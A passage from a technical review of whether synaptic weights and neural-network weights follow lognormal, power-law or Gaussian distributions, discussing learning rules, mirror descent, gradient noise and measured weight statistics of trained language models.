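If the factor a shrinks values on average but sometimes exceeds 1, the additions keep the values away from zero and the distribution settles into a stable form with a power-law tail. The probability of exceeding t falls as t^(−κ), where κ solves E[a^κ] = 1. If ln a is normal with mean −m and variance s², κ is 2m/s². Proportional changes can therefore produce either a lognormal or a power law.

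Loewenstein and colleagues found that spines change roughly in proportion to their size, and their fitted model works much like the pull on the logarithm described above. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues point out in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) that the mice were not learning a specific task. Learning might change synapses differently.

### Hebbian and homeostatic rules

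A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active. A homeostatic rule weakens connections when activity is high, which limits firing rates. Scheler simulated both kinds and concluded that only Hebbian rules produce lognormal weights and gains.

The model had 1,000 source neurons, 1,000 target neurons and 200 inhibitory neurons. Before adding any learning, Scheler varied the widths of the distributions with 5% or 10% of the possible connections present. The spread of the target neurons' firing rates depended heavily on the spread of their gains and hardly at all on the spread of the weights. This is because, in the formula for the model neuron, gain multiplies the neuron's whole input, while differences among its 50 or 100 incoming weights mostly average out. The fastest target neurons in this model should therefore mostly be the ones with high gain, which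 gives some theoretical support for looking at gain first. This result depends on strong connections being scattered at random.

Scheler's Hebbian rules for a weight and a gain are

w_ij′ = w_ij + λ w_ij (r_i r_j − μ) and g_j′ = g_j + λ g_j (r_j − μ),

where λ is a learning rate and μ a threshold. The homeostatic rules have a minus sign in front of λ. (The journal version prints the two weight rules identically, but Scheler's preprint has the minus sign.) The Hebbian rules gave lognormal distributions from uniform or Gaussian starting values, and the homeostatic rules gave normal ones. Scheler explained this as the difference between multiplying and adding, and inferred that excitability in the brain must follow a Hebbian rule.

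The explanation is incomplete, because the homeostatic rule also multiplies by the current gain. The two rules differ in the direction of their feedback. If a neuron has gain g and net input u, its rate is gu. Under the homeostatic rule, the gain falls when the rate is above μ and rises when it is below, so it settles at μ/u. Since u is a sum over many inputs, it is roughly normal and varies little between neurons, so the gains are also roughly normal and vary little. The Hebbian rule has the same balance point, but there it is unstable. A gain slightly above it grows faster and faster, and a gain slightly below it shrinks towards zero. If the neurons start with equal gains, their rates are roughly normal, and each step changes the logarithm of the gain by about λ(r_j − μ). The gains therefore look lognormal for a while, but their distribution keeps widening.

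Scheler found that Hebbian learning alone makes the values escalate and that the system needs rounds of homeostatic learning to stabilise. A mix of 80% Hebbian and 20% homeostatic learning best matched the measured widths. But if both parts used the same λ and μ, the mix would be equivalent to Hebbian learning at 60% of the speed. This would slow the runaway growth but not prevent it, so the width would depend on when the simulation stopped.

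Homeostatic rules can also produce skewed gains. If each neuron has its own target rate μ_j and the targets are lognormal, gains that settle at μ_j/u_j will be close to lognormal too. The assumption is realistic because the ground-state rates that Levenstein and Okun describe differ widely between neurons.

Noise in the homeostatic rule can also produce a skewed distribution of gains. Suppose each step of the rule includes a random proportional change with standard deviation s. For small steps, the gains of neurons with the same input settle into a gamma distribution with shape 2λμ/s² − 1. A gamma distribution with shape 3 has the same spread on a log scale as a lognormal with a σ* of 1.87, which is almost exactly Scheler's average for measured gains. So the gain data don't show that excitability follows a Hebbian rule.

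### The update rule and the starting weights

Artificial networks make it possible to choose the learning rule and then look at the weights. Pogodin and colleagues worked out what to expect for a broad class of rules. Training reduces a loss, l(w), which measures the network's errors as a function of its weights. Gradient descent picks the next weights by minimising a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving far:

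l(w^t) + ∇l(w^t)·(w − w^t) + (1/2η) ‖w − w^t‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the familiar update, w^(t+1) = w^t − η∇l(w^t), with learning rate η. The penalty here is the ordinary squared distance. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance, each built from a convex function φ, the potential:

D(w, v) = φ(w) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)·(w − v)

Replacing the squared-distance penalty with D(w, w^t)/η and minimising again gives

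∇φ(w^(t+1)) = ∇φ(w^t) − η∇l(w^t).

The algorithm transforms the weights with ∇φ, takes an ordinary gradient step and transforms them back. The steps add together in the space of transformed weights, called the dual space, so if the total change there is a sum of many small contributions, it should be close to Gaussian.

With φ(w) = ½‖w‖², the transformation leaves the weights as they are, and mirror descent is gradient descent. With φ(w) = Σ|w_i| ln|w_i|, the negative entropy, the transformation is essentially a logarithm. The update becomes

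w^(t+1) = w^t exp(−η ∇l(w^t) sign(w^t)),

applied to each weight separately. This is the exponentiated gradient algorithm, which changes weights proportionally and never changes their sign. Writing ξ for a Gaussian total change and w⁰ for the starting weight, the two algorithms end with

w = w⁰ + ξ for gradient descent and |w| = |w⁰| e^ξ for exponentiated gradient.

To prove that the change is Gaussian, Pogodin and colleagues used linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and mirror descent ends at the set closest to the starting point, as measured by D. Solving for that set with Lagrange multipliers gives

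∇φ(w^∞) = ∇φ(w⁰) + Xᵀλ.

Each row of X is one training input, and λ here has one number per example. The change in a single weight is therefore a sum over all the examples, and a version of the central limit theorem applies to it. The proof requires weakly correlated inputs, independent starting weights, far fewer examples than weights, and a total change that is small compared with the starting weights in the dual space. The loss and the data affect the size of the change but not the shape of its distribution.

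The last condition limits what the result implies for a histogram of final weights, because if training changes the weights only a little, the final distribution is mostly the initial one. Exponentiated gradient gives a lognormal if the weights start out lognormal or nearly equal. If they start out Gaussian, a small proportional change leaves their absolute values close to half-normal. Gradient descent doesn't produce a lognormal from a Gaussian start, though it could largely preserve an existing one. In all these cases except the nearly equal start, the largest weights after training are mostly the ones that were largest before it.

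Pogodin and colleagues tested the theory on networks that break several of its assumptions. They took four types of image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with 0.3 to 53.4 million weights, and fine-tuned each network to 100% accuracy on a small set of new images. The number of images was roughly the square root of the number of weights. They used exponentiated gradient, ordinary gradient descent and a third method with a potential based on the 3-norm. The weight changes were close to Gaussian in the dual space that matched the training method, and usually less so in the others. In a few networks trained with the 3-norm, the ordinary distance fitted slightly better than the correct one, but the analysis always separated proportional from additive updates.

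The same method needs measurements from before and after learning, and neuroscientists usually have only one or the other. Pogodin and colleagues showed that the two groups of spine sizes that Dorkenwald and colleagues found could have come from either exponentiated gradient or the 3-norm rule, depending on the starting sizes. They still conclude that the data rule out ordinary gradient descent. That conclusion seems too strong, because small additive changes would leave an already skewed distribution skewed.

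The shape of the weight distribution can depend on the task when training data are plentiful. Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution*, studied the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sums its weighted inputs and gives one of two answers. They trained one perceptron (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), whose weights were lognormal. After a few examples, the student's weights were Gaussian. As the number of examples grew, their distribution came to resemble the teacher's, although nothing in the training favoured a lognormal.

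A large weight in such a student is informative because it matches a large weight in the rule the student has learned. Language models usually train on many more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have weights, and their weights can move far from their starting values. The small-change theorem therefore probably doesn't apply to their initial training. Fine-tuning may come closer to meeting its conditions.

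### Networks trained with other rules

*Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* proposes replacing gradient descent with the exponentiated rule in models of the brain, because the rule produces lognormal weights and never switches a synapse between excitatory and inhibitory. According to the abstract of a talk on this work at the computational neuroscience meeting CNS 2026, the rule also learns better than gradient descent when only a few inputs carry relevant signals, and it copes better with synapse pruning. Proportional updates suit tasks with few relevant inputs because a weight that receives a consistent signal grows exponentially and soon exceeds the others, so the largest weights would tend to be the useful ones.

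Multiplicative updates have been hard to use in large networks because the weights tend to grow exponentially. *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced Madam, a multiplicative version of the standard optimiser Adam. Madam clips the weights to limit their growth.

Nishida, Kıral and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks*, replaced the clipping with a proportional decay and added proportional noise. Their algorithm, LMD, trained a vision transformer from scratch to 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.1% for AdamW (the usual form of Adam with weight decay) and 60.1% for Madam. The overall size (norm) of the weights was 55 with LMD, 261 with AdamW and 577 with Madam. On the language model GPT-2, LMD reached a loss of 2.925, while AdamW,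 with shorter training sequences, reached 2.937. Large networks can therefore learn with synapse-like updates if the updates include a restoring term.

The lognormal in LMD's name refers to the uncertainty about each individual weight, which Nishida and colleagues assume is lognormal. The weights within a trained matrix could still have almost any distribution. Since multiplicative updates can't change a weight's sign, LMD represents each weight as the difference between two positive numbers. Even if both numbers were lognormal across the matrix, their difference would not be lognormal.

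A learning rule can produce a heavy tail without being multiplicative. *Error-driven Input Modulation* (Dellaferrera and Kreiman, 2022) compared backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, with a more brain-like rule called PEPITA. PEPITA runs each input through the network twice, adding a random projection of the network's error to the input the second time. It updates a hidden unit's weights using the change in the unit's activation between the two runs, multiplied by the activity coming into it.

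Dellaferrera and Kreiman used two learning rules, PEPITA and backpropagation, to train a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was similar, at 98.0% for PEPITA and 98.6% for backpropagation. The first-layer weights had similar distributions under both rules. In the output layer, a normal distribution fitted the backpropagation weights well, while the PEPITA weights spread more widely and followed a Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. A t-distribution has an extra parameter and includes the normal as a limiting case, so it should fit at least about as well, but the difference in fit was large.

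PEPITA trains the output layer the same way backpropagation does, by adding the error times the incoming activity. The heavier tail must therefore come from something else, most likely the different activity that the output layer receives from the hidden units. The experiment shows that the learning rule in one layer can change the weight distribution in another, but it is small, with only 10,240 output weights.

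Competition between connections can also produce skew. *Self-regulated emergence of heavy-tailed weight distributions in evolving complex network architectures* (Li, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025) simulated networks of 100 nodes and 912 connections. At each step, the simulation started activity at a random node, let it spread briefly and increased each weight by an amount proportional to the product of the activity at its two ends. It then rescaled the weights to keep the total into or out of each node constant, so every increase in one connection shrank its neighbours proportionally.

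This additive rule produced heavy-tailed weights only if the activity stayed close to where it started, a restriction Li and colleagues call extremely unrealistic. When the network could also drop little-used connections and add new ones, heavy tails appeared over a much wider range of conditions. The fitted model reproduced the weight distributions of two real wiring maps, from the worm *C. elegans* and the mouse retina.

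### Skewed weights without skewed activity, and the reverse

A network with lognormal weights does not automatically have a few dominant units. Koulakov, Hromadka and Zador (2008), in *Correlated connectivity and the distribution of firing rates in the neocortex*, modelled cortex as a network in which each neuron's rate is the weighted sum of the other neurons' rates:

f_i = Σ_j W_ij f_j

Drawing the weights independently from a lognormal with σ = 1 produced firing rates that varied by only about 5% between neurons, because each neuron's many inputs averaged out. Multiplying all the outgoing weights of each neuron by a random factor didn't produce lognormal rates either, because every neuron still received a similar mixture of inputs. Multiplying all the incoming weights of each neuron by its own lognormal factor v_i did produce lognormal rates.

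In this linear model, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor is equivalent to changing its gain, because the factor can move outside the sum. The result therefore agrees with Scheler's simulation, in which differences in gain affected firing rates more than the spread of individual weights did. Koulakov and colleagues preferred to attribute the differences in gain to the synapses, because they knew of no evidence that neurons' firing mechanisms differ enough to explain them.

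They also found a learning rule that creates the required pattern:

dW_ij/dt = ε₁ f_i^α W_ij^β f_j^γ − ε₂ W_ij

The first term is Hebbian growth and the second is decay. At equilibrium, each neuron's rate is proportional to S_i^((1−β)/(1−α−β)), where S_i is a sum over the neuron's inputs. Random wiring makes these sums vary slightly, with a roughly normal distribution. In the main simulation, α = β = 0.4, so the exponent is 3 and small relative differences triple. This amplification grows without limit as α + β approaches 1. Because the learning rule magnifies normal differences on a log scale, both the rates and the weights are close to lognormal. Neurons in the tail of this model are there because their wiring gave them a small initial advantage.

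The model predicts that some neurons should have much stronger incoming synapses on average than others. In the simulation, the logarithm of a neuron's average incoming strength had a standard deviation of 0.64 across neurons. Loewenstein and colleagues traced 5% of the variance in log spine size to differences between neurons, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.17. Their sample was small, but it doesn't support differences as large as the model requires.

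Skewed activity can also arise when the weights aren't skewed and the cells don't differ. Roxin and colleagues argued in 2011 that cortical neurons receive roughly normal total inputs, but their firing rates rise more steeply as input increases, which stretches the high end of the rate distribution. If the inputs are normal and the response is exponential, the rates are exactly lognormal. For example, if each neuron's rate doubled with every 2 millivolts of extra input, and average inputs varied between neurons with a standard deviation of 2.3 millivolts, the rates would have a σ* of 2.2, which is Scheler's average for living animals.

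Gain would be skewed too. The slope of an exponential curve is proportional to its height, so the fastest neurons would also respond most strongly to a small change in input, even if all the neurons were identical. A neuron's gain would then depend on where it currently sits on the curve. Different neurons could have high gain when the inputs changed, so a list of high-gain units made on one set of inputs might not hold for another.

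Most hidden units in trained networks lack this strong curvature. The common ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a normal input with mean zero gives zeros half the time and half-normal values otherwise. The closest match is the softmax function in the attention mechanism of language models, which exponentiates a set of scores. Normally distributed scores would become lognormal attention weights, apart from a shared scaling factor.

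Depth is another source of lognormal activity. In a deep ReLU network with random Gaussian weights, scaled in the standard way to keep activity steady, each layer of n units multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length is therefore roughly normal with variance 5L/n. Hanin and Nica proved this kind of result for products of large random matrices. Across random draws of the weights, the length of the vector has a σ* of about 3 for 100 layers of 100 units, but only 1.1 for 32 layers of 4,096 units, which is closer to the proportions of a language model.

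This lognormal describes the overall size of a layer's activity, not the differences between its units. Once the previous layer's activity is fixed, the inputs to all the units in the next layer are independent draws from the same normal distribution. An untrained network can therefore show a wide lognormal without having any unusual units. Pooling activations from many layers or many random networks could hide this, because it would mix half-normal distributions of different scales into one that looks heavier-tailed.

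### Heavy tails from gradient noise

Ordinary gradient descent adds its updates, but the noise in it can act as a multiplier. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues analysed this in 2021 for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts y from an input a, and let the loss be ½(aw − y)². One update gives

w′ = (1 − ηa²) w + ηay.

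This is a Kesten process because the factor multiplying w varies randomly with the input. If a is standard normal, the factor occasionally exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the weight's distribution develops a power-law tail even though the inputs are Gaussian.

Heavy tails need large steps and small batches. The tail exponent κ solves E|1 − ηa²|^κ = 1. The variance becomes infinite at κ = 2, where the equation reduces to 1 − 2η + 3η² = 1, giving a critical learning rate of η = 2/3. At a learning rate of 0.1, κ is above 10, and the tail would be unnoticeable in practice. Averaging the gradient over a batch of b examples makes the factor less variable and raises the critical learning rate to 2/(1 + 2/b), which is about 1.9 for a batch of 32.

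They also need a long run at a constant learning rate, with new examples throughout and inputs that are sometimes very large. If ηa² is always between 0 and 2, the factor never exceeds 1 in size and no power law appears. Normalising the inputs, clipping large gradients and lowering the learning rate late in training all work against the effect, and most large-model training uses some of these.

Even under the right conditions, the power law describes how a single weight varies over time or between repeated runs. A histogram of one matrix would have the same shape only if its weights behaved like independent copies of the same process. A rare burst of noise could instead move many weights at once, which would rescale the whole histogram without giving it a heavier tail.

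### Whether lognormal weights help a network to learn

A lognormal might also persist because it is useful. Zhong and colleagues calculated how many random associations a perceptron can store if its weights must follow a given distribution. Without any constraint, the limit is 2 associations per weight, and a perceptron near that limit has normally distributed weights. For any other distribution, the capacity is

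2 (E[w(x) x])²,

where x is a standard normal variable and w(x) is the increasing function that turns it into the required distribution, scaled to a mean square of 1. The expression in brackets equals 1 only if the distribution is already normal. Every other distribution lowers the capacity.

For a single population of lognormal weights, w(x) = exp(σx − σ²) and the capacity is 2σ² exp(−σ²). The capacity peaks at σ = 1 (σ* ≈ 2.7), where the perceptron stores 0.74 associations per weight. The best possible distribution of non-negative weights, derived by Brunel and colleagues, has half the weights at zero and allows 1 association per weight.

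Zhong and colleagues modelled a more realistic case with separate lognormal distributions for excitatory and inhibitory weights whose average effects cancel. The widths that gave the highest capacity were close to those measured in mouse auditory cortex. This match is suggestive, but the peak is broad in the single-population version. Any σ* between 2.1 and 3.6 gives at least 85% of the maximum capacity, and that range includes the values from all the larger synapse studies. A brain that had never been optimised for storage could easily fall within it.

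The calculation compares only lognormal distributions with each other, so it can't explain why synaptic weights would be lognormal. It also gives no reason to expect lognormal weights in artificial networks, where weights can take either sign, because an unconstrained perceptron stores the most when its weights are normally distributed.

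## Measurements of weights in trained networks

Researchers rarely find lognormal weights in ordinary trained networks, and there is little theoretical reason to expect them, because gradient descent adds its updates to the weights. In most weight matrices of trained language models, the weight magnitudes are very close to half-normal, apart from a small number of huge outliers. Some attention matrices are more skewed, but a lognormal fits those badly too.

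### The body of the distribution

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, each token receives information from other tokens. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what that information is. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately through a wide set of hidden units.

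Ding fitted every matrix separately, using a Weibull distribution with shape k and scale λ. Under this distribution, the fraction of values below x is F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^k). Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(1 − F)) = k ln x − k ln λ,

so a plot of the left side against ln x is a straight line with slope k. The points on this plot become noisy at both ends, so Ding fits the line only to the middle 80% of the absolute weights. A lower k means that the sizes are more spread out, and k = 1 is the exponential distribution.

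A line fits the middle 80% of the half-normal distribution well, with a slope k of 1.205, even though the half-normal is not a Weibull distribution. This slope is the reference for untrained Gaussian weights of any scale, but only for fits to the middle 80%. When no values are dropped, the slope is 1.151. Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from before, during and after training. Before training, its individual matrices had a k of 1.205 ± 0.001, which agrees with the reference.

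Ding measured 12 trained models from seven families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion weights. The median k of each model's feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204. These medians are all within 1.6% of the reference value, even though the models differ in activation function, normalisation and starting scale, and their amounts of training data differ by a factor of about 100.

The shape of the distribution is not left over from the starting weights. In 347 of 360 Pythia matrices, the total change during training was larger than the starting matrix. In the matrices that write a layer's results back into the network, the median cosine similarity between starting and final weights was only 0.03 to 0.09. Training therefore replaced the weights almost completely but produced the same distribution, as a sum of many small updates might. Most of the largest weights in these matrices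 were not among the largest at the start.

The table breaks down the comparison of Weibull, gamma and lognormal fits to 1,220 matrices by type of matrix.

| Matrices | Number | Lognormal fits best | Lognormal's typical error at the 99th percentile | Weibull's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B after one training step | 128 | 0% | factor of 6.2 | factor of 1.30 |
| Feed-forward | 475 | 0% | factor of 5.7 | factor of 1.26 |
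| Attention value and output | 304 | 0% | factor of 5.4 | factor of 1.22 |
| Query and key, keys shared between heads | 184 | 0% | factor of 3.9 | factor of 1.06 |
| Query and key, separate keys for each head | 64 | 3% | factor of 10.6 | factor of 1.33 |
| Query, key and value stored as one matrix | 56 | 5% | factor of 3.9 | factor of 1.15 |
| Shallow feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 11% | no family fits | no family fits |

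The lognormal fit best of the three for only about six of the 1,220 matrices. It overestimates the 99th percentile by a factor of four to ten, but part of that error comes from the fitting method, which uses only the shape of the density inside the middle 80% and does not require the curve to put 10% of the weights above that range. For an exact half-normal, the best lognormal under this method has a σ of about 1.14 and a 99th percentile about six times too high, which matches the first row of the table. A lognormal forced through the half-normal's 10th and 90th percentiles still has too high a 99th percentile, but only by a factor of 1.8.

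Ding did not include the half-normal in this comparison. It would probably have fit well, because the Weibull's errors are almost the same for trained feed-forward matrices as for Gaussian ones. If the Weibull overestimates the 99th percentile by 30% on Gaussian weights and by 26% on trained ones, the trained weights' 99th percentile can be only a few per cent higher than a Gaussian's.

The narrow range of k also limits how much the units can differ. Suppose the weights coming into each hidden unit are Gaussian, and the logarithm of their scale varies between units with a standard deviation of τ. Mixing these scales lowers k by a fraction of about 0.45τ². The lowest feed-forward median, 1.186, then corresponds to a τ of about 0.19, or a σ* of 1.2. With that spread, the 10% of units with the strongest incoming weights would hold about 14% of the total, so ranking the units of a typical feed-forward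 matrix by the size of their weights would not reveal a small group that dominates the rest. A few exceptional units could still exist, because a fit to the middle 80% would miss them.

### Skewed attention matrices and nearly silent units

The clearest departures from the half-normal are in the query and key matrices of OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their median k is between 0.76 and 0.99, and one key matrix has a k of 0.25. If the Weibull curves also fit the tail, the largest 10% of the weights would make up 33% of the total at k = 0.99 and 42% at k = 0.76. The true shares are probably a few points lower, since the same calculation gives 29% for a half-normal, when the correct value is 26%. Still, these matrices are about as concentrated as the connections between cortical neurons, for which the fit by Song and colleagues implies a share of 36%.

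The query and key matrices still don't have a lognormal shape. In OLMo-2, the lognormal fit best for 3% of them, the gamma for 34% and the Weibull for 62%. All three missed the 1st percentile by a factor of roughly 60 to 200, because these matrices contain many weights very close to zero. A low k here therefore partly reflects an excess of tiny weights rather than a population of strong ones.

In the OLMo models, each attention head has its own keys. Five other models (LLaMA-3, Mistral and three versions of Qwen) share each set of keys among several heads, and their query and key matrices are much closer to the half-normal, with medians of 1.10 to 1.16. Sharing may limit how specialised the keys can become, but the two groups also differ in training data and methods. Ding lists several possible causes but does not test them.

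Some heads may simply have much smaller weights than others. A matrix made of Gaussian blocks with different scales would also have a low k and an excess of tiny weights. The skew would then be between heads rather than between individual weights, which would make it more useful for deciding what to study. Fitting each head separately would show whether this is the case.

Ding ran this kind of check on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and found a group of unusual units. In all seven Qwen models with 3 billion or more weights, k dropped far below the reference in some of the first few feed-forward layers, to as low as 0.34. The four Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights and the nine models from other families showed no such drop. The histograms of the affected layers contain a second population of small weights, which appears as either a separate peak or a shoulder.

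In the second layer of Qwen2.5-7B, much of this second population belongs to particular hidden units. Each hidden unit in this architecture has two sets of incoming weights, whose results it multiplies together, and one set of outgoing weights. For 5,031 of the 18,944 units, at least 90% of the weights in each set were below the line dividing the two populations. If small weights in one set were unrelated to small weights in the others, only about 530 units would meet this condition. The typical weight is about 0.001 in these units and 0.01 in the others.

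The effects of a tenfold reduction in each of the three sets of weights multiply, so on similar inputs such a unit would contribute roughly a thousandth as much as a normal one. About a quarter of the units in this layer therefore probably do almost nothing, though Ding did not test this by recording their activations or removing them. If the estimate is right, weight statistics are useful here for ruling units out, since the remaining three quarters form a single ordinary population in which none clearly stands out.

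### The largest weights

For eight of the models, Ding also divided the largest weight in each layer by the layer's 99th percentile. The median ratio was between 7 and 11 in the five Pythia models, 17 in two Qwen models and 28 in OLMo-1-7B. The highest ratio in any layer was 107, also in OLMo-1-7B.

Gaussian weights cannot produce ratios like these. Among ten million half-normal values, the largest is typically about 5.33 standard deviations from zero and the 99th percentile is at 2.58, so their ratio is 2.1. For a lognormal with a σ* of 3, the largest value is typically 5.20 standard deviations above the median on the log scale and the 99th percentile is 2.33 above it, so the ratio is 3^(5.20 − 2.33), or about 23. A layer in a 7-billion-weight model has roughly 200 million weights, and at that size the ratios rise to 2.3 for the half-normal and 42 for the lognormal.

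The weights do not follow a lognormal distribution of about the width reported for synapses, although the largest weight alone would be consistent with one. Under that lognormal, the 99th percentile would be 13 times the median, whereas in most trained matrices it is close to the 3.8 times expected from a half-normal distribution. The lognormal would also put many weights between the bulk and the largest weight. Out of ten million weights, about 750 would be more than five times the 99th percentile, but Ding describes only one or a small handful of weights per matrix that separate from the rest.

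That description cannot hold for every layer. Ding also measured excess kurtosis, which reached 197 in one layer of Pythia-70m. This statistic is based on fourth powers, so it is very sensitive to outliers, and it is zero for a Gaussian. No weight in that model is more than 15.7 times its layer's 99th percentile, or about 40 standard deviations if the bulk is Gaussian. Even if every outlier were that large, about one in every 14,000 weights would have to be an outlier to produce a kurtosis of 197, which is more than 200 weights in a layer of three million. A few layers therefore seem to have a real population of large weights, and it would be useful to know whether those weights belong to the same units.

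The outliers develop during training. After one step, the largest weights in the attention-output and feed-forward matrices of Pythia-70m were about as large as the fitted body predicts. By step 5,000, one weight had reached a size of about 1.0, or 9.8 times the 99th percentile. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, the largest weight was 1.2, or 14.3 times the 99th percentile. The fitted body gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ for a weight that large. Most of the growth in the largest weights happened in the first 4% of training. The typical weight grew by only a third over the whole run.

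An outlier that appears this early and stays for the rest of training is unlikely to be noise, but its size alone doesn't show what it does. Other researchers have found single weights, known as super weights, whose removal badly damages a language model. Ding uses the same name for any isolated large weight but did not test removing them, so some of these outliers may be essential and others irrelevant.

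### Why other studies reach different conclusions

Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, conclude that the weights of large models are Gaussian. They calculated the kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian) of each matrix in nine language, vision and multimodal models, and the averages ranged from 2.83 to 3.33. However, they first discarded every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean, so their measurements excluded any super weights.

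Discarding weights beyond three standard deviations lowers the kurtosis of a Gaussian from 3 to 2.83 and removes 0.27% of its values. Eight of the nine models had a kurtosis above 2.83 and lost between 0.49% and 0.82% of their weights, about two to three times the Gaussian share, so their weights are slightly heavier-tailed than Gaussian. If the scale of Gaussian weights varied by about 20% from unit to unit within a matrix, 0.57% of them would fall outside the cut, which would be enough to explain the lower end of the models' range.

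The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matched the cut-off Gaussian exactly, with no variation between layers. Freshly initialised weights would give this result, so the model's trained weights may not have loaded correctly.

With that correction, Ding broadly agrees with Si and colleagues about the body of the distribution. Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024), in *Spectra*, also report good Gaussian fits for nine language models with 99 million to 3.9 billion weights. They fitted the curves to histograms, in which the bulk of the weights dominates, and did not test the tails.

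Si and colleagues go further and argue that the weights behave like independent random noise. A histogram can't establish this, because shuffling a matrix's entries destroys what it computes without changing the histogram. To adapt a language model to eight tasks, they added random noise to its weight matrices and trained only the 72 numbers that set the strength of the noise. The average score was 78.6, compared with 71.7 when they trained only the model's final classifier and 88.2 when they trained all the weights. Scaled noise thus provided about 40% of the improvement gained by training all the weights. The rest depended on setting individual weights to particular values, which limits the claim.

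#### The case for t-distributions

In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted Student's t-distributions to the weights of about 30 networks. They found that most weights follow a t-distribution better than a normal one, which seems to contradict the Gaussian conclusion. A smaller ν (the degrees of freedom) means a heavier tail, and they treat a ν above 10 as practically normal. The average ν was 1.7 for Mistral-7B, 2.0 for GPT-2, 6.8 for LLaMA2-7B, 10.1 for BLOOM-7B and 13.5 for FLAN-T5.

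Mixing Gaussians of different widths can produce a t-distribution, as Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. In Pythia-70m at the first training step, every matrix has a k of 1.205, but pooling matrices whose scales differ by a factor of 1.9 lowers the fitted k to 1.153. Dotzel and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each matrix separately and averaging the results.

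They did not check whether scale differs within a matrix. If each unit's weights in LLaMA2-7B were Gaussian, the scales would have to vary between units with a σ* of about 1.3 to produce the model's average ν. This is slightly more variation than Ding's feed-forward fits allow, but the LLaMA2-7B average also includes query and key matrices, which tend to be more skewed. The t-distribution and the near-Gaussian body can therefore both be fair descriptions of many models.

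The two teams' results for Mistral-7B contradict each other. In a t-distribution with a ν of 2, the 90th percentile of the absolute weights is 3.6 times the median, and the ratio is higher at a ν of 1.7. In a half-normal distribution the ratio is 2.4, and Ding found that the absolute weights in Mistral's feed-forward matrices were close to half-normal, as in the other models. Both teams used public weights, so anyone could check the results. Some of the published results suggest problems with the t-distribution fits. The rows for Falcon-7B and BLOOM-560M are identical in every number, which is probably a copying error. For the language model BERT, the fitted t-distribution was clearly worse than the normal, even though a t-distribution can approximate a normal as closely as needed.

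Dotzel and colleagues also tested their conclusion by compressing models to four bits per weight, which limits each weight to one of 16 values. The best spacing of those values depends on the weights' distribution. Spacing derived from a t-distribution with ν = 5 usually preserved accuracy better than spacing derived from a normal distribution. On LLaMA2-7B, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 71.96% with the t-spacing and 71.20% with the normal spacing.

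This is weak evidence about the shape of the weight distribution, because the t-spacing might do better even on perfectly Gaussian weights. The compression method divides each block of 128 weights by the largest weight in the block. In a Gaussian block, the largest weight is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, but the normal spacing places its outermost value at 1.85 standard deviations. Its 16 values are therefore too spread out for the weights they represent, and the t-spacing puts more of its values near zero.

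#### Small networks

Earlier studies of small networks found more skew. Fortuin and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer on handwritten digits. Its weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution, in which absolute values are exponentially distributed. In a 20-layer image network, the weights in the early layers had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and those in the later layers were approximately Gaussian.

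One suggested explanation is that a unit in an early layer responds to a small part of the image, so it has a few large weights inside that region and many near zero outside it. In networks trained on handwritten digits, another possible cause is that pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black, and a weight from a black pixel receives no updates. The first layer therefore mixes trained weights with weights that have barely moved from their starting values.

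Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers on three sets of small images. They divided the absolute weights in each network by the largest one and found that truncated Pareto and truncated normal distributions fitted best. A truncated Pareto is a power law with a maximum value, so it has no far tail. The good fit of the truncated normal suggests that the data do not strongly favour a power law.

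Girrbach and colleagues used a measure that depends mainly on the largest weight in each row and column of a matrix, and compared its value before and after shuffling the matrix. If the large weights belonged mostly to a few units, shuffling would spread them out and change the measure. Shuffling changed the measure for the first layer in 60 of 72 network designs, but never made a detectable difference in later layers.

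Large weights in those layers therefore seem to be scattered at random among the units. The first layer is different because some pixels carry more information than others. These networks are tiny, and outliers in language models may be arranged differently, but the result is a reason to run a similar test before assuming that large weights are concentrated in particular units.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

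A separate line of research, begun by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, reports heavy tails in the spectra of trained weight matrices rather than in the individual weights. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and their squares (the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose) form its spectrum. In a matrix of independent Gaussian weights, the spectrum has a sharp upper limit. Martin and Mahoney found that trained networks often have many eigenvalues beyond such a limit, and that these roughly follow a power law. They and others have used the shape of this tail to predict a network's quality without test data. In 2025, He and colleagues used it in AlphaDecay, a method that sets the strength of weight decay separately for each part of a language model.

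A heavy-tailed spectrum is compatible with Gaussian weights because each weight is a sum of contributions from all the directions:

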